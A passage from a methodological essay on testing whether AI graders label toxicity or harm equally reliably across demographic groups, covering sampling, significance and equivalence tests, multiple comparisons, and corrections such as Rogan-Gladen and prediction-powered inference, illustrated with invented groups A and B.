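For an audit of toxicity or stereotypes, expert labels under a written definition are probably the best main reference, provided that people from the affected groups help write and apply the definition. Auditors should then use separate ratings from members of those groups as a check, at least on the texts where disagreement is most likely. A reliability gap that appears against both references is much stronger evidence about the grader than a gap that appears against only one.

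## How should a difference in reliability between groups be tested?

After choosing whose ratings to use as the reference, an auditor still needs a statistic, a sample and a test. The auditor needs to choose the statistic in advance because the choice can reverse a significant result. In the invented example of groups A and B, the grader is significantly less reliable on group A under one standard test and on group B under another.

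A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Define the groups, including whether a text belongs to a group because of its subject, its author or its recipient, and who decides. Mistakes here hide gaps. If a tenth of the texts in each of two groups really belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points looks like 8. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, one author assigned the target group for 113 of the 1,400 replies, and no second person checked those labels.
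2. Choose the statistic that answers the audit's question, and the largest gap in it that would be acceptable.
3. Work out how many texts each group needs and sample each group separately.
4. Have the same kind of people rate every group's texts, with the same number of ratings per text (at least three) and without seeing the grader's label. Several ratings per text allow the auditor to estimate the human ceiling for each group.
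5. Run the chosen test and report the gap with a confidence interval.
6. Publish each group's table of four counts, with any sampling weights.

### Sampling by group and by label

Each group needs its own sample because a random sample of posts contains few about a small group. Sampling by group doesn't distort a statistic calculated within one group, but sampling by label can, because it changes the base rate. If an auditor balanced group B's sample so that half the texts were harmful, the grader's kappa would rise from 0.55 to 0.75, even though its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. Balancing group A's sample the same way would barely change its kappa, from 0.79 to 0.80, so most of the kappa gap between the groups would disappear.

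The usual correction is to weight each text by one over its chance of selection. If an auditor kept every harmful text and a tenth of the harmless ones, each harmless text would count ten times.

Auditors don't know the human labels until people read the texts, so they may sample by the grader's label instead. Suppose the grader reads 10,000 texts about group B and flags 880, and people then label 500 of the flagged texts and 500 of the others. Without weights, estimated sensitivity would be about 0.98, because flagged texts are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting corrects the estimate to 0.80, but it then depends on the five or six harmful texts found among the unflagged ones, each of which represents about 18 texts. Its standard error is about 0.068, compared with 0.057 for a simple random sample of 1,000 texts. Oversampling flagged texts therefore makes it easier to measure how many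 flags people confirm, but harder to measure how many harmful texts the grader misses. To find misses, it is better to oversample unflagged texts that a second grader or a keyword list marks as suspicious.

More elaborate sampling also has trade-offs. Mehrotra and colleagues trained a program to predict which raters the AI's labels would match worst and request more ratings from them, then used weights to correct for the unequal sampling. Compared with uniform sampling, this lowered the error on offensiveness for raters over 50 from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0.

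Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of texts that an audited model has to score by picking those expected to reduce uncertainty most. *Audit Me If You Can* measures the gap between groups in AUC, here a measure of how reliably the model scores toxic comments above harmless ones. On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, their method needed 144 texts to bring the error in the measured gap down to 0.02, while sampling in fixed proportions needed an average of 5,956. For an error of 0.05, the figures were 80 and 452.

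These savings matter to an outside auditor who pays for each query and already has labelled texts. They matter less when human labels are the main expense, because the method requires existing labels. AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it would not reveal a grader that added a constant to one group's scores.

### Running the tests on groups A and B

For a share such as sensitivity or specificity, the simplest test divides the gap by its standard error:

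z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts behind them. For sensitivity, n₁ and n₂ count only the harmful texts, 400 about group A and 50 about group B, not the full 1,000 in each group. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The table gives z without its sign and shows which group has the higher value. Kappa and AC1 need different formulas for the standard error.

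| Statistic | Group A | Group B | z | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags confirmed | 0.86 | 0.45 | 7.2 | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.55 | 4.4 | A |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.7 | A, but not significant |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.88 | 3.5 | B |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5 | B |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 6.2 | B |

Significance can't settle which statistic to use, since the data show clear gaps in both directions. A larger z means that the gap is larger relative to its standard error, not that the statistic is more relevant. If the audit is about harmful texts that the grader misses, the relevant row is sensitivity, even though it has the smallest z.

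The sensitivity result also depends on the version of the test. The formula above gives 1.7. A common variant, which assumes equal sensitivity in the standard error, gives 2.1, which is significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.052. With only 50 harmful texts about group B, the data are inconclusive. An auditor should name the version of the test in advance too.

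### Testing whether kappas are equal

The z for kappa depends on kappa's standard error. When Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, he gave a formula for the standard error that usually produced too large a value. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected it. For group B, the old formula gives a standard error of 0.057 and the correct one gives 0.052. The old formula would lower z from 4.4 to 4.0.

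With more than two groups, Joseph Fleiss's chi-square test compares each group's kappa with a weighted average:

Q = Σ (κ_g − κ̄)² / Var(κ_g)

κ_g is the kappa for group g, and Var(κ_g) is its squared standard error. The average κ̄ weights each kappa by 1/Var(κ_g), so precise estimates count for more. If all the true kappas are equal, Q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a common statistics program, describes this test and also covers PABAK and AC1.

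In the example, κ̄ is 0.76, much closer to group A's kappa because that estimate is more precise. Q is 19.1, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for two groups. With two groups, Q is the square of z.

Donner, Eliasziw and Klar proposed another test in 1996. It assumes that all groups share one kappa, calculates the counts this would produce, and measures how far the real counts are from them. If π is the average of the human's and the grader's flagging rates for a group, the expected shares are:

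both flag: π² + κπ(1 − π)

they disagree: 2π(1 − π)(1 − κ)

neither flags: (1 − π)² + κπ(1 − π)

The shared kappa that fits the two groups is 0.742, which gives these expected counts:

| | Group A, observed | Group A, expected | Group B, observed | Group B, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 360 | 347.6 | 40 | 52.4 |
| They disagree | 100 | 124.8 | 58 | 33.2 |
| Neither flags | 540 | 527.6 | 902 | 914.4 |

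The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all six cells. It is 27.4, again with one degree of freedom. Most of it comes from one cell, disagreements about group B, where 58 were observed and 33 would be expected if both groups had the same kappa.

This test treats the two raters as interchangeable and assumes that they flag at the same rate. That may be reasonable for two doctors, but it's doubtful for an AI grader, because audits are partly meant to find graders that flag more readily than people do. In group B, the grader flags 8.8% of the texts and the human flags 5%. Fleiss's test with Cohen's kappa doesn't assume equal rates. Albayrak's *Package 'kaphom'*, for the programming language R, runs versions of both tests from each group's counts, but it also uses a kappa that treats the raters as interchangeable.

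The same goodness-of-fit approach can test whether AC1 is equal across groups, but it can give too many false alarms. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, simulated pairs of groups with equal AC1 and between 20 and 80 cases each. The goodness-of-fit test wrongly found a difference up to 17% of the time, when its error rate should have been 5%. The score test they derived stayed close to 5% in most settings, but was too conservative when agreement was very high and the samples were small.

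None of these tests can show whether reliability is lower in one group because the grader is worse there or because the base rate is lower. The grader with equal error rates in every group had a kappa of 0.79 at a base rate of 40% and 0.43 at 5%. With 1,000 texts per group, a test would almost certainly report that gap as significant.

### Responses that share a prompt

The tests so far assume that each text is independent of the others. In practice, an audit often collects several chatbot responses to each prompt, and a grader that misunderstands one response is likely to misunderstand the others. For m responses per prompt whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is approximately:

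effective sample size = number of texts / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 texts carry as much information as 455 independent ones, so the z of 3.5 for PABAK would fall to about 2.4.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for the correlation between responses to the same prompt. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps every response to each one, and recalculates the gap in reliability between the groups. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form a confidence interval. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes this method and a faster one based on formulas. If both groups' texts come from the same prompts, as in an identity-swap test, each draw has to keep both versions together.

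*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* used a cluster bootstrap because its 1,400 replies answered only 1,056 hateful messages. It also shows why auditors shouldn't compare two confidence intervals by eye. One model judged the same pairs of replies in two ways, with kappas of 0.245 (95% interval 0.198 to 0.301) and 0.353 (0.284 to 0.425). These intervals overlap, but the bootstrap interval for the difference between the kappas was 0.053 to 0.163, entirely above zero.

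### What shuffling the group labels tests

Another popular method is a permutation test. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the texts many times, recalculates the gap each time, and checks whether the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from shuffled labels. The test requires no formula for the standard error and works with any statistic.

Shuffling treats any text about group A as interchangeable with any text about group B, which requires the groups to have the same base rate as well as the same error rates. In the example of the grader that is equally accurate for both groups, the base rates are 40% and 5%. After shuffling, about 22.5% of the texts in each group are harmful, and both kappas are close to 0.74. The real gap of 0.36 is far larger than the gaps shuffling produces, so the test rejects equality even though only the base rates differ.

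The remedy is to shuffle group labels separately among the texts that humans labeled harmful and those they labeled harmless. Each group then keeps its base rate, and a gap larger than the shuffled ones means that the grader's errors differ between groups for texts with the same human label. For sensitivity, this is the same as Fisher's exact test, so the p-value in the example is again 0.052. If responses share a prompt, the shuffling also has to keep them together.

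### Regression

A regression can adjust for several differences between the groups at once. One version predicts whether the grader agrees with the human label:

log-odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁ group + β₂ label + β₃ (group × label) + β₄ difficulty

Here group is 1 for texts about group B, and label is 1 for texts that people call harmful. The interaction term, β₃, is easy to leave out, but it should be included because the difference between groups can depend on the label. The example has no measure of difficulty, so that term is omitted. Without the interaction, the estimated odds of agreement are about 1.6 times as high for group B. With it, they are 2.1 times as high for group B among harmless texts but 0.44 times as high among harmful ones. The interaction is significant, with a z of about 3.5.

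The results are easier to explain when the model predicts the grader's label instead of its agreement with the human label. Compared with a text about group A that has the same human label, a text about group B has 0.44 times the odds of being flagged if it is harmful and 0.48 times if it is harmless. Because these ratios are nearly equal, a single difference in severity could explain both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity for group B, if the grader needs stronger signs of harm before it flags a text about that group. The same pattern could arise if the harmful texts about group B were subtler and the harmless ones blander, which is why difficulty should be included in the model.

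Using disagreement among the human raters as the measure of difficulty can hide part of the group difference, so the auditor should report the regression with and without this term.

When texts share prompts, the regression also needs a random effect for each prompt, a term that lets some prompts be harder than others. This makes it a generalized linear mixed model, which the US standards agency NIST recommends for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). These models estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the aim is to improve the statistical validity of benchmark evaluations. Comparing demographic groups is a different purpose, but an auditor can add group and its interaction with the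 human label to the same kind of model.

### How many texts does a test need?

The number of texts needed to detect a gap between two shares is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. For a sensitivity of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in the other, n is about 196 texts per group, all of which must be texts that people call harmful. Finding that many takes about 3,920 random texts per group at a base rate of 5%, and 490 at a base rate of 40%.

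Halving the gap more than triples the number of texts needed. Detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.85 requires, in each group, about 683 harmful texts, or 13,660 randomly sampled texts if 5% are harmful.

The example had 400 harmful texts about group A but only 50 about group B, so its power to detect the 10-point gap was about 40%. Adding texts about group A would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.057 if there were still 50 about group B. With 400 harmful texts about group A, the auditor would need about 153 harmful texts about group B, which would take a random sample of roughly 3,050 texts about that group.

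When harm is rare, testing specificity takes a much smaller random sample than testing sensitivity, because nearly every text is harmless and so counts toward specificity. Auditors may be tempted to report the well-measured gap in false alarms and say little about misses.

### A non-significant gap is not evidence of equality

Suppose a grader catches 18 of 20 harmful texts about one group and 14 of 20 about another. The gap is 20 points, but z is only 1.6, which is not significant at the 5% level. It would be accurate to report "no significant difference" even though the grader may miss three times as many harmful texts about the second group.

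To show that a gap is acceptably small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. This reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is too large unless the data show otherwise. The usual form is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice:

1. Choose the largest acceptable gap, δ, before seeing the data.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is the gap ± 1.645 standard errors.
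3. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.

The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. With δ set at 0.10 for each statistic, the example gives three different results:

| Statistic | Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | A real gap, but within the limit |
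| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.33 | Larger than the limit |

The specificity gap is both statistically significant and acceptably small. This is possible because one test checks whether the gap differs from zero, and the other checks whether it is smaller than the margin δ. With a δ of 0.05, the second test would have been inconclusive.

The limit also has to suit the statistic's scale. PABAK changes twice as much as observed agreement, so a limit of 0.10 on PABAK is equivalent to 0.05 on agreement. For example, if the interval for the difference between groups is 0.02 to 0.06 on agreement, it is 0.04 to 0.12 on PABAK. An auditor who used a limit of 0.10 for both would find the groups equivalent on agreement but get an inconclusive result on PABAK.

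Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. If the true sensitivity is 0.90 in both groups, showing that the gap is below 0.05 with 80% power takes about 617 harmful texts per group. At a base rate of 5%, that is around 12,300 random texts per group. Few audits could collect this much data, and those that can't should report the confidence interval for the gap and leave the question open.

### Several groups at once

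Comparing every pair of seven groups takes 21 tests. If the grader were equally reliable for all groups and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 66%. The tests share groups, so the actual chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

One approach is to test all the groups together first, with Fleiss's Q for example, and compare pairs only if that test is significant. The pairwise tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method ranks the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps. It is better suited to a first search for problems than to a final judgment of a grader.

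Correcting for multiple comparisons requires larger samples. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, an auditor needs about 196 harmful texts per group without correction, and about 376 under the strictest threshold for 21 comparisons. Comparing each group only with the average of the others reduces the number of tests from 21 to seven.

Some of the gap between the best and worst groups will be due to chance. *CulturalRiddles* reported kappas from 0.65 to 0.98 for 57 communities. If every community had a true kappa of 0.83, about 445 answers and evenly balanced labels, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 0.12. The reported range of 0.33 is much wider, but an auditor who treated all of it as real would overstate the differences.

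Testing intersections of groups makes the shortage of data worse. A grader can look fair on gender and on race while treating their combinations differently. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful texts about white men and Black women and 85% of those about Black men and white women, with equal numbers of each. Its sensitivity is then 90% for men, women, Black people and white people, so testing gender or race alone would show no gap. But two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. If each combination requires 196 harmful texts, the audit needs 5,880 harmful texts, or about 118,000 random texts if 5% are harmful. Mehrotra and colleagues left intersections out of their study of raters partly for this reason.

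Partial pooling gets more out of small groups. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves the least certain estimates furthest:

pooled estimate = w × group's own figure + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true values, and s is the standard error of the group's own figure. Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.88 and τ is 0.04. A group with a sensitivity of 0.70 on 20 harmful texts has a w of about 0.23, so its pooled estimate is 0.84. A group with a sensitivity of 0.80 on 400 texts has a w of about 0.86, so its estimate moves only to 0.81. The second group is now more worrying, which is reasonable because 20 texts give only a rough estimate of the first group's sensitivity.

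For intersections, a mixed model can include terms for gender and race, plus a partially pooled term for each combination of the two. The combination term estimates how far the grader's errors on texts about Black women, for example, differ from what the gender and race terms alone would predict.

Partial pooling has a serious drawback for a fairness audit. If the grader fails on a small group, pooling understates the failure because the group has so few texts. The pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more labels, but the auditor should publish the raw counts beside them and shouldn't conclude from a pooled estimate alone that the grader is reliable for a group.

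### How large a gap is too large?

No test can choose δ. The best-known limits come from essay scoring, where Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for high-stakes exams and included the consequences for subgroups in the evidence that a scoring program needs. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise the three limits in common use at the testing company ETS and elsewhere:

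- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between program and human should be at least 0.70.
- The program's agreement with a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average program score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The first limit is a correlation of 0.70 because, at that value, the program accounts for about half of the variance in human scores (0.70² = 0.49). Neither fairness nor the consequences of an error justify choosing half. Casabianca and colleagues call such limits rules of thumb.

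An auditor can apply the limits to each group separately, but a program can pass in every group and still have a large gap between groups. For example, a program could score one group 0.14 standard deviations too high and another 0.14 too low and meet the third limit for both, even though its errors for the two groups differ by 0.28 standard deviations. The first limit is also harder to meet for groups whose texts are alike or whose harmful texts are rare. Group B could barely pass, since its kappa can't exceed 0.71 at the observed flagging rates.

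The second limit is the most useful for comparing groups because it accounts for the human ceiling. The stereotype grader in *Redirected, Not Removed* was 0.08 below its human ceiling, which would pass if the same limit applied to ordinary kappa. Applying the limit to caste and religion separately would require the grader's kappa and the human ceiling for each. Its weakness is that it allows lower grader agreement on texts where people disagree more.

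Casabianca and colleagues explore another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true human score / variance of the true human scores)

The true human score is the average that a text would receive from an unlimited number of raters. Noise in the human ratings doesn't lower the PRMSE, but estimating it requires at least some texts with two or more ratings. Like the ICC, the PRMSE is lower for a group whose texts are more alike, even if the errors are the same size. It has no accepted minimum, and it can conflict with the older measures. Casabianca and colleagues found one exam question with a poor PRMSE of 0.25 but a weighted kappa of 0.86, well above the usual minimum.

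It makes more sense to base δ on the consequences of using the labels. Suppose a platform deletes every post that the grader flags and receives 100,000 harmless posts about each group. At the specificities in the example, it would wrongly delete 10,000 posts about group A and roughly 5,000 about group B. Whether those 5,000 extra deletions are acceptable depends on how easily people can appeal and on what the platform gains by using the grader. It is easier to debate this openly than to debate whether a kappa gap of 0.10 is acceptable.

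### Comparing the grader with a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror avoid a fixed limit on agreement by asking whether the grader is at least as good as another human rater. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), at least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, text by text, whether the grader or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both. The grader beats the person if:

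ρ_grader > ρ_person − ε

ρ_grader is the share of texts on which the grader does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person is the reverse. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the grader. The difference has to be statistically significant after a correction for testing several people, and the grader passes if it beats at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some prompt.

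The standard test gives one result for the whole set of texts, so it doesn't compare groups of texts. An auditor could run it separately for each group, but a pass for one group and a fail for another wouldn't prove that the grader treats them differently, since a smaller sample alone can cause a fail. The test is also easier to pass when human raters agree less with each other.

Rare labels are a bigger problem. Suppose three people label 100 texts about group B and all flag the same five as harmful. A program that never flags anything ties with each person on 95 texts and loses on five, so ρ_grader is 0.95 and ρ_person is 1. With ε at 0.10, the program beats all three people and passes, although it misses every harmful text. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for imbalanced labels, and an audit of rare harms should use that version or test sensitivity directly. They also propose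 a version that accounts for minority opinions, meaning those of raters who disagree with the majority. These raters may not belong to the group that the texts are about.

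## What happens to an audit when the grader's errors depend on the group?

An audit usually reports a disparity, such as how much more often a chatbot gives harmful replies to one group than to another. If an AI grader counted the harmful replies, its errors affect that figure. In the invented example, people flag 40% of the texts about group A and 5% of those about group B, so harm is 8 times as common for A. The grader flags 42% and 8.8%, which makes harm look only 4.8 times as common.

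### How errors enter a measured disparity

The share of texts that a grader flags depends on the base rate and on the grader's two error rates:

measured rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the share of texts that are harmful and that the grader catches, and the second is the share that are harmless but that it wrongly flags. The sum is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42 for group A and 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0505 = 0.088 for group B.

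Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

crossover = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The crossover is the base rate at which the grader's errors cancel out. The grader overstates base rates below it and understates those above it. The crossover is 50% for group A and about 20% for group B. Both groups' base rates are below their crossovers, so the grader overstates both, by 5% for group A and 76% for group B. The error is larger for group B because its base rate is much further below its crossover.

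The size of the distortion also depends on whether the audit reports the disparity as a difference or a ratio. The measured difference between the groups is 33.2 percentage points, close to the true difference of 35, but the measured ratio is 4.8 while the true ratio is 8.0.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 for both groups, the measured rates would be 42% and 14%, a ratio of only 3.0 and a difference of 28 points. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives the general rule that equal error rates multiply the difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. If the grader is better than chance, this factor is positive, so equal error rates can make a real disparity look smaller. Unlike error rates that differ by group, they can't create a disparity or reverse its direction.

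### Hidden, invented and reversed disparities

A grader's net error for a group is its false alarms minus its misses, each as a share of all the group's texts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out how net errors affect a comparison:

measured gap = true gap + net error for the first group − net error for the second

The net error is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 points for group A and 4.8 − 1.0 = 3.8 points for group B, so the measured gap is 35 + 2.0 − 3.8 = 33.2 points. The measured gap would disappear if group B's net error exceeded group A's by exactly the true gap, and it would reverse if the difference were larger. If there is no true gap, any difference in net error creates a measured one.

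| Disparity | True rates, groups 1 and 2 | Sensitivity and specificity, group 1 | Sensitivity and specificity, group 2 | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 20% and 10% | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 18% and 18% |
| Invented | 10% and 10% | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.45 and 0.95 | 18% and 9% |
| Reversed | 20% and 15% | 0.60 and 0.975 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 14% and 22% |

In every row, the grader agrees with people on 90% of the texts about each group, so a test for equal observed agreement, or equal PABAK, would find no reliability gap. Misses and false alarms both lower agreement, but they move the measured rate in opposite directions. Two groups with 10% disagreement each could therefore have a measured gap that is wrong by as much as 20 points.

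Crayton found a distortion of this kind in a comparison of prompts instead of demographic groups. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts put different kinds of pressure on them. An automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim, and another language model, not a person, supplied the reference labels. The scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. (The samples were too small to show that these rates really differed.)

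On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. The increase was 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero.

In a simulated drug trial in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the drug raised the log-odds of side effects by 1.0. Two annotators had similarly high accuracy, but their labels gave estimates that were wrong in opposite directions. One undercounted side effects among treated patients, which lowered the estimate to 0.37. The other undercounted them among untreated patients, which raised it to 1.43.

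Assigning texts to the wrong group also introduces error into an audit. If there are two groups and the mistakes are random, they shrink the measured gap between groups. If there are more than two groups and the classifier leaves some cases unlabelled, the mistakes can shrink or widen the gap, according to *Who Gets Counted?* (2026).

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows a grader's error rates can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate turns the formula for the measured rate into:

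measured rate = base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the correction:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this is (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.40. For group B, it is (0.088 + 0.9495 − 1) / 0.7495 = 0.05. Both match the human labels.

An auditor who has validated the grader only on pooled data has one sensitivity (0.889) and one specificity (0.930) for both groups. Correcting the disparity estimate with these values makes it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

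| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 35.0 points |
| Grader, uncorrected | 42% | 8.8% | 4.8 | 33.2 points |
| Corrected with each group's error rates | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 35.0 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 42.8% | 2.2% | 19 | 40.5 points |

The pooled false-alarm rate is 7.0%, but the grader wrongly flags only 5.1% of the harmless texts about group B. The pooled correction therefore subtracts more false alarms for group B than the grader made. If the grader had flagged fewer than 7.0% of the texts about group B, the corrected rate would have been negative. The pooled correction still gives exactly the right overall rate, 22.5%, so comparing it with the overall human figure would not reveal the problem.

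*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure on real data, with two language models in place of two groups. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the grader's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

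Separate error rates avoid this bias, but they can make the result too uncertain to be useful. Fiedler's estimate with separate rates was close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points. When Crayton corrected another comparison separately for each prompt, using 48 labelled answers per prompt, the interval ran from −15 to +20 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so any error in the estimated rates affects the result more as this number approaches zero.

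The correction also can't recover harms that a grader never flags. If the grader flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Researchers sometimes apply one group's error rates to another group because they have none for the second. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. Its calibration sample contained no pairs of human reviews, but the study applied the sample's error rates to such pairs anyway, which it calls a "plausible but untested assumption". Most pooled corrections in a fairness audit would rest on the same kind of assumption, that error rates measured on some groups hold for others.

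### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a newer correction that does not require sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the grader's average is from the human average on a sample and subtracts that from the grader's average on all the texts. For group B, it might go like this:

1. The grader labels 100,000 texts and flags 9.1% of them.
2. People label a random 1,000 of those texts and flag 5.0%.
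3. The grader flagged 8.8% of the same 1,000, so its net error is 3.8 points.
4. The estimate is 9.1 − 3.8 = 5.3%.

The estimate is higher than the 5.0% from human labels alone because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of flagged texts than the larger set. The grader's errors can depend on the text in any way, as long as the sample is random.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the grader counts:

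estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all texts − grader's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. A λ of about 0.44 minimises the uncertainty for group B and gives an estimate of 5.1%.

PPI on the whole dataset gives an unbiased overall rate but doesn't fix the comparison between groups. In the original example, the grader flags 25.4% of all 2,000 texts and people flag 22.5%, so the overall correction is 2.9 points. Subtracting it from both groups gives 39.1% and 5.9%, which still differ by 33.2 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case in which a model's errors average zero overall because it rates one group too favorably and the other too harshly by the same amount. The overall correction is then zero, but the comparison is still wrong. Drawing a random sample from each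 group and running PPI separately on each fixes this.

How much the grader helps depends on the group. The table below shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated rate for groups A and B, with 1,000 human labels per group and unlimited grader labels. It uses the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Group A | Group B |
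|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.55 | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| PPI | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 0.94 | 0.56 |

For group B, where harm is rare, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but it improves precision only as much as about 500 extra human labels would, compared with 1,700 for group A.

### Do the published methods let errors vary by group?

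Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. Their simulations assume the same sensitivity and specificity for every text. They sketch a version in which errors depend on features of the text, which could include group, but leave developing it to future work.

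Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a different question, whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They estimate the grader's error rates from a small human sample and convert the limit into a limit on the share of flagged texts:

limit on flags = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × safety limit

Feng and colleagues then lower this limit to allow for uncertainty, and certify the model if the grader flags fewer texts than the lowered limit. The method uses one pair of error rates for all texts, and they suggest separate rates for different types of response as future work.

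Pooling the error rates could lead an audit to certify a group's texts as safe when they are not. Suppose the safety limit is 4% harmful texts. With the pooled error rates from the example and 100,000 grader labels, the limit on flags is 10.2%, or about 9.2% after the allowance for uncertainty. The grader flags 8.8% of the texts about group B, so the test would certify them as safe, although 5% are harmful. With group B's own error rates, the limit on flags would be 8.1% even before the allowance, so the test would not certify them.

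Mehrotra and colleagues' method lets errors vary by group and estimates a separate average for each group, but the groups are of raters, not texts. When GPT-5.2 labeled offensiveness without worked examples, intervals based on its labels alone contained the true group average 12% of the time, compared with 95% after correction. In simulations, requesting more ratings from the group whose ratings the model predicted worst helped most when that group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rate was at least 20 points higher for it. An auditor could adapt the method by using the text's group instead of the rater's.

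*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the grader instead of the final estimate. Its method looks for groups of comparisons on which the grader is systematically wrong and adjusts the grader's output for those groups. Users can specify a group in advance, but the guarantees are weaker for rare groups. So far, the method covers only comparisons between two answers.

### How much bias would overturn the finding?

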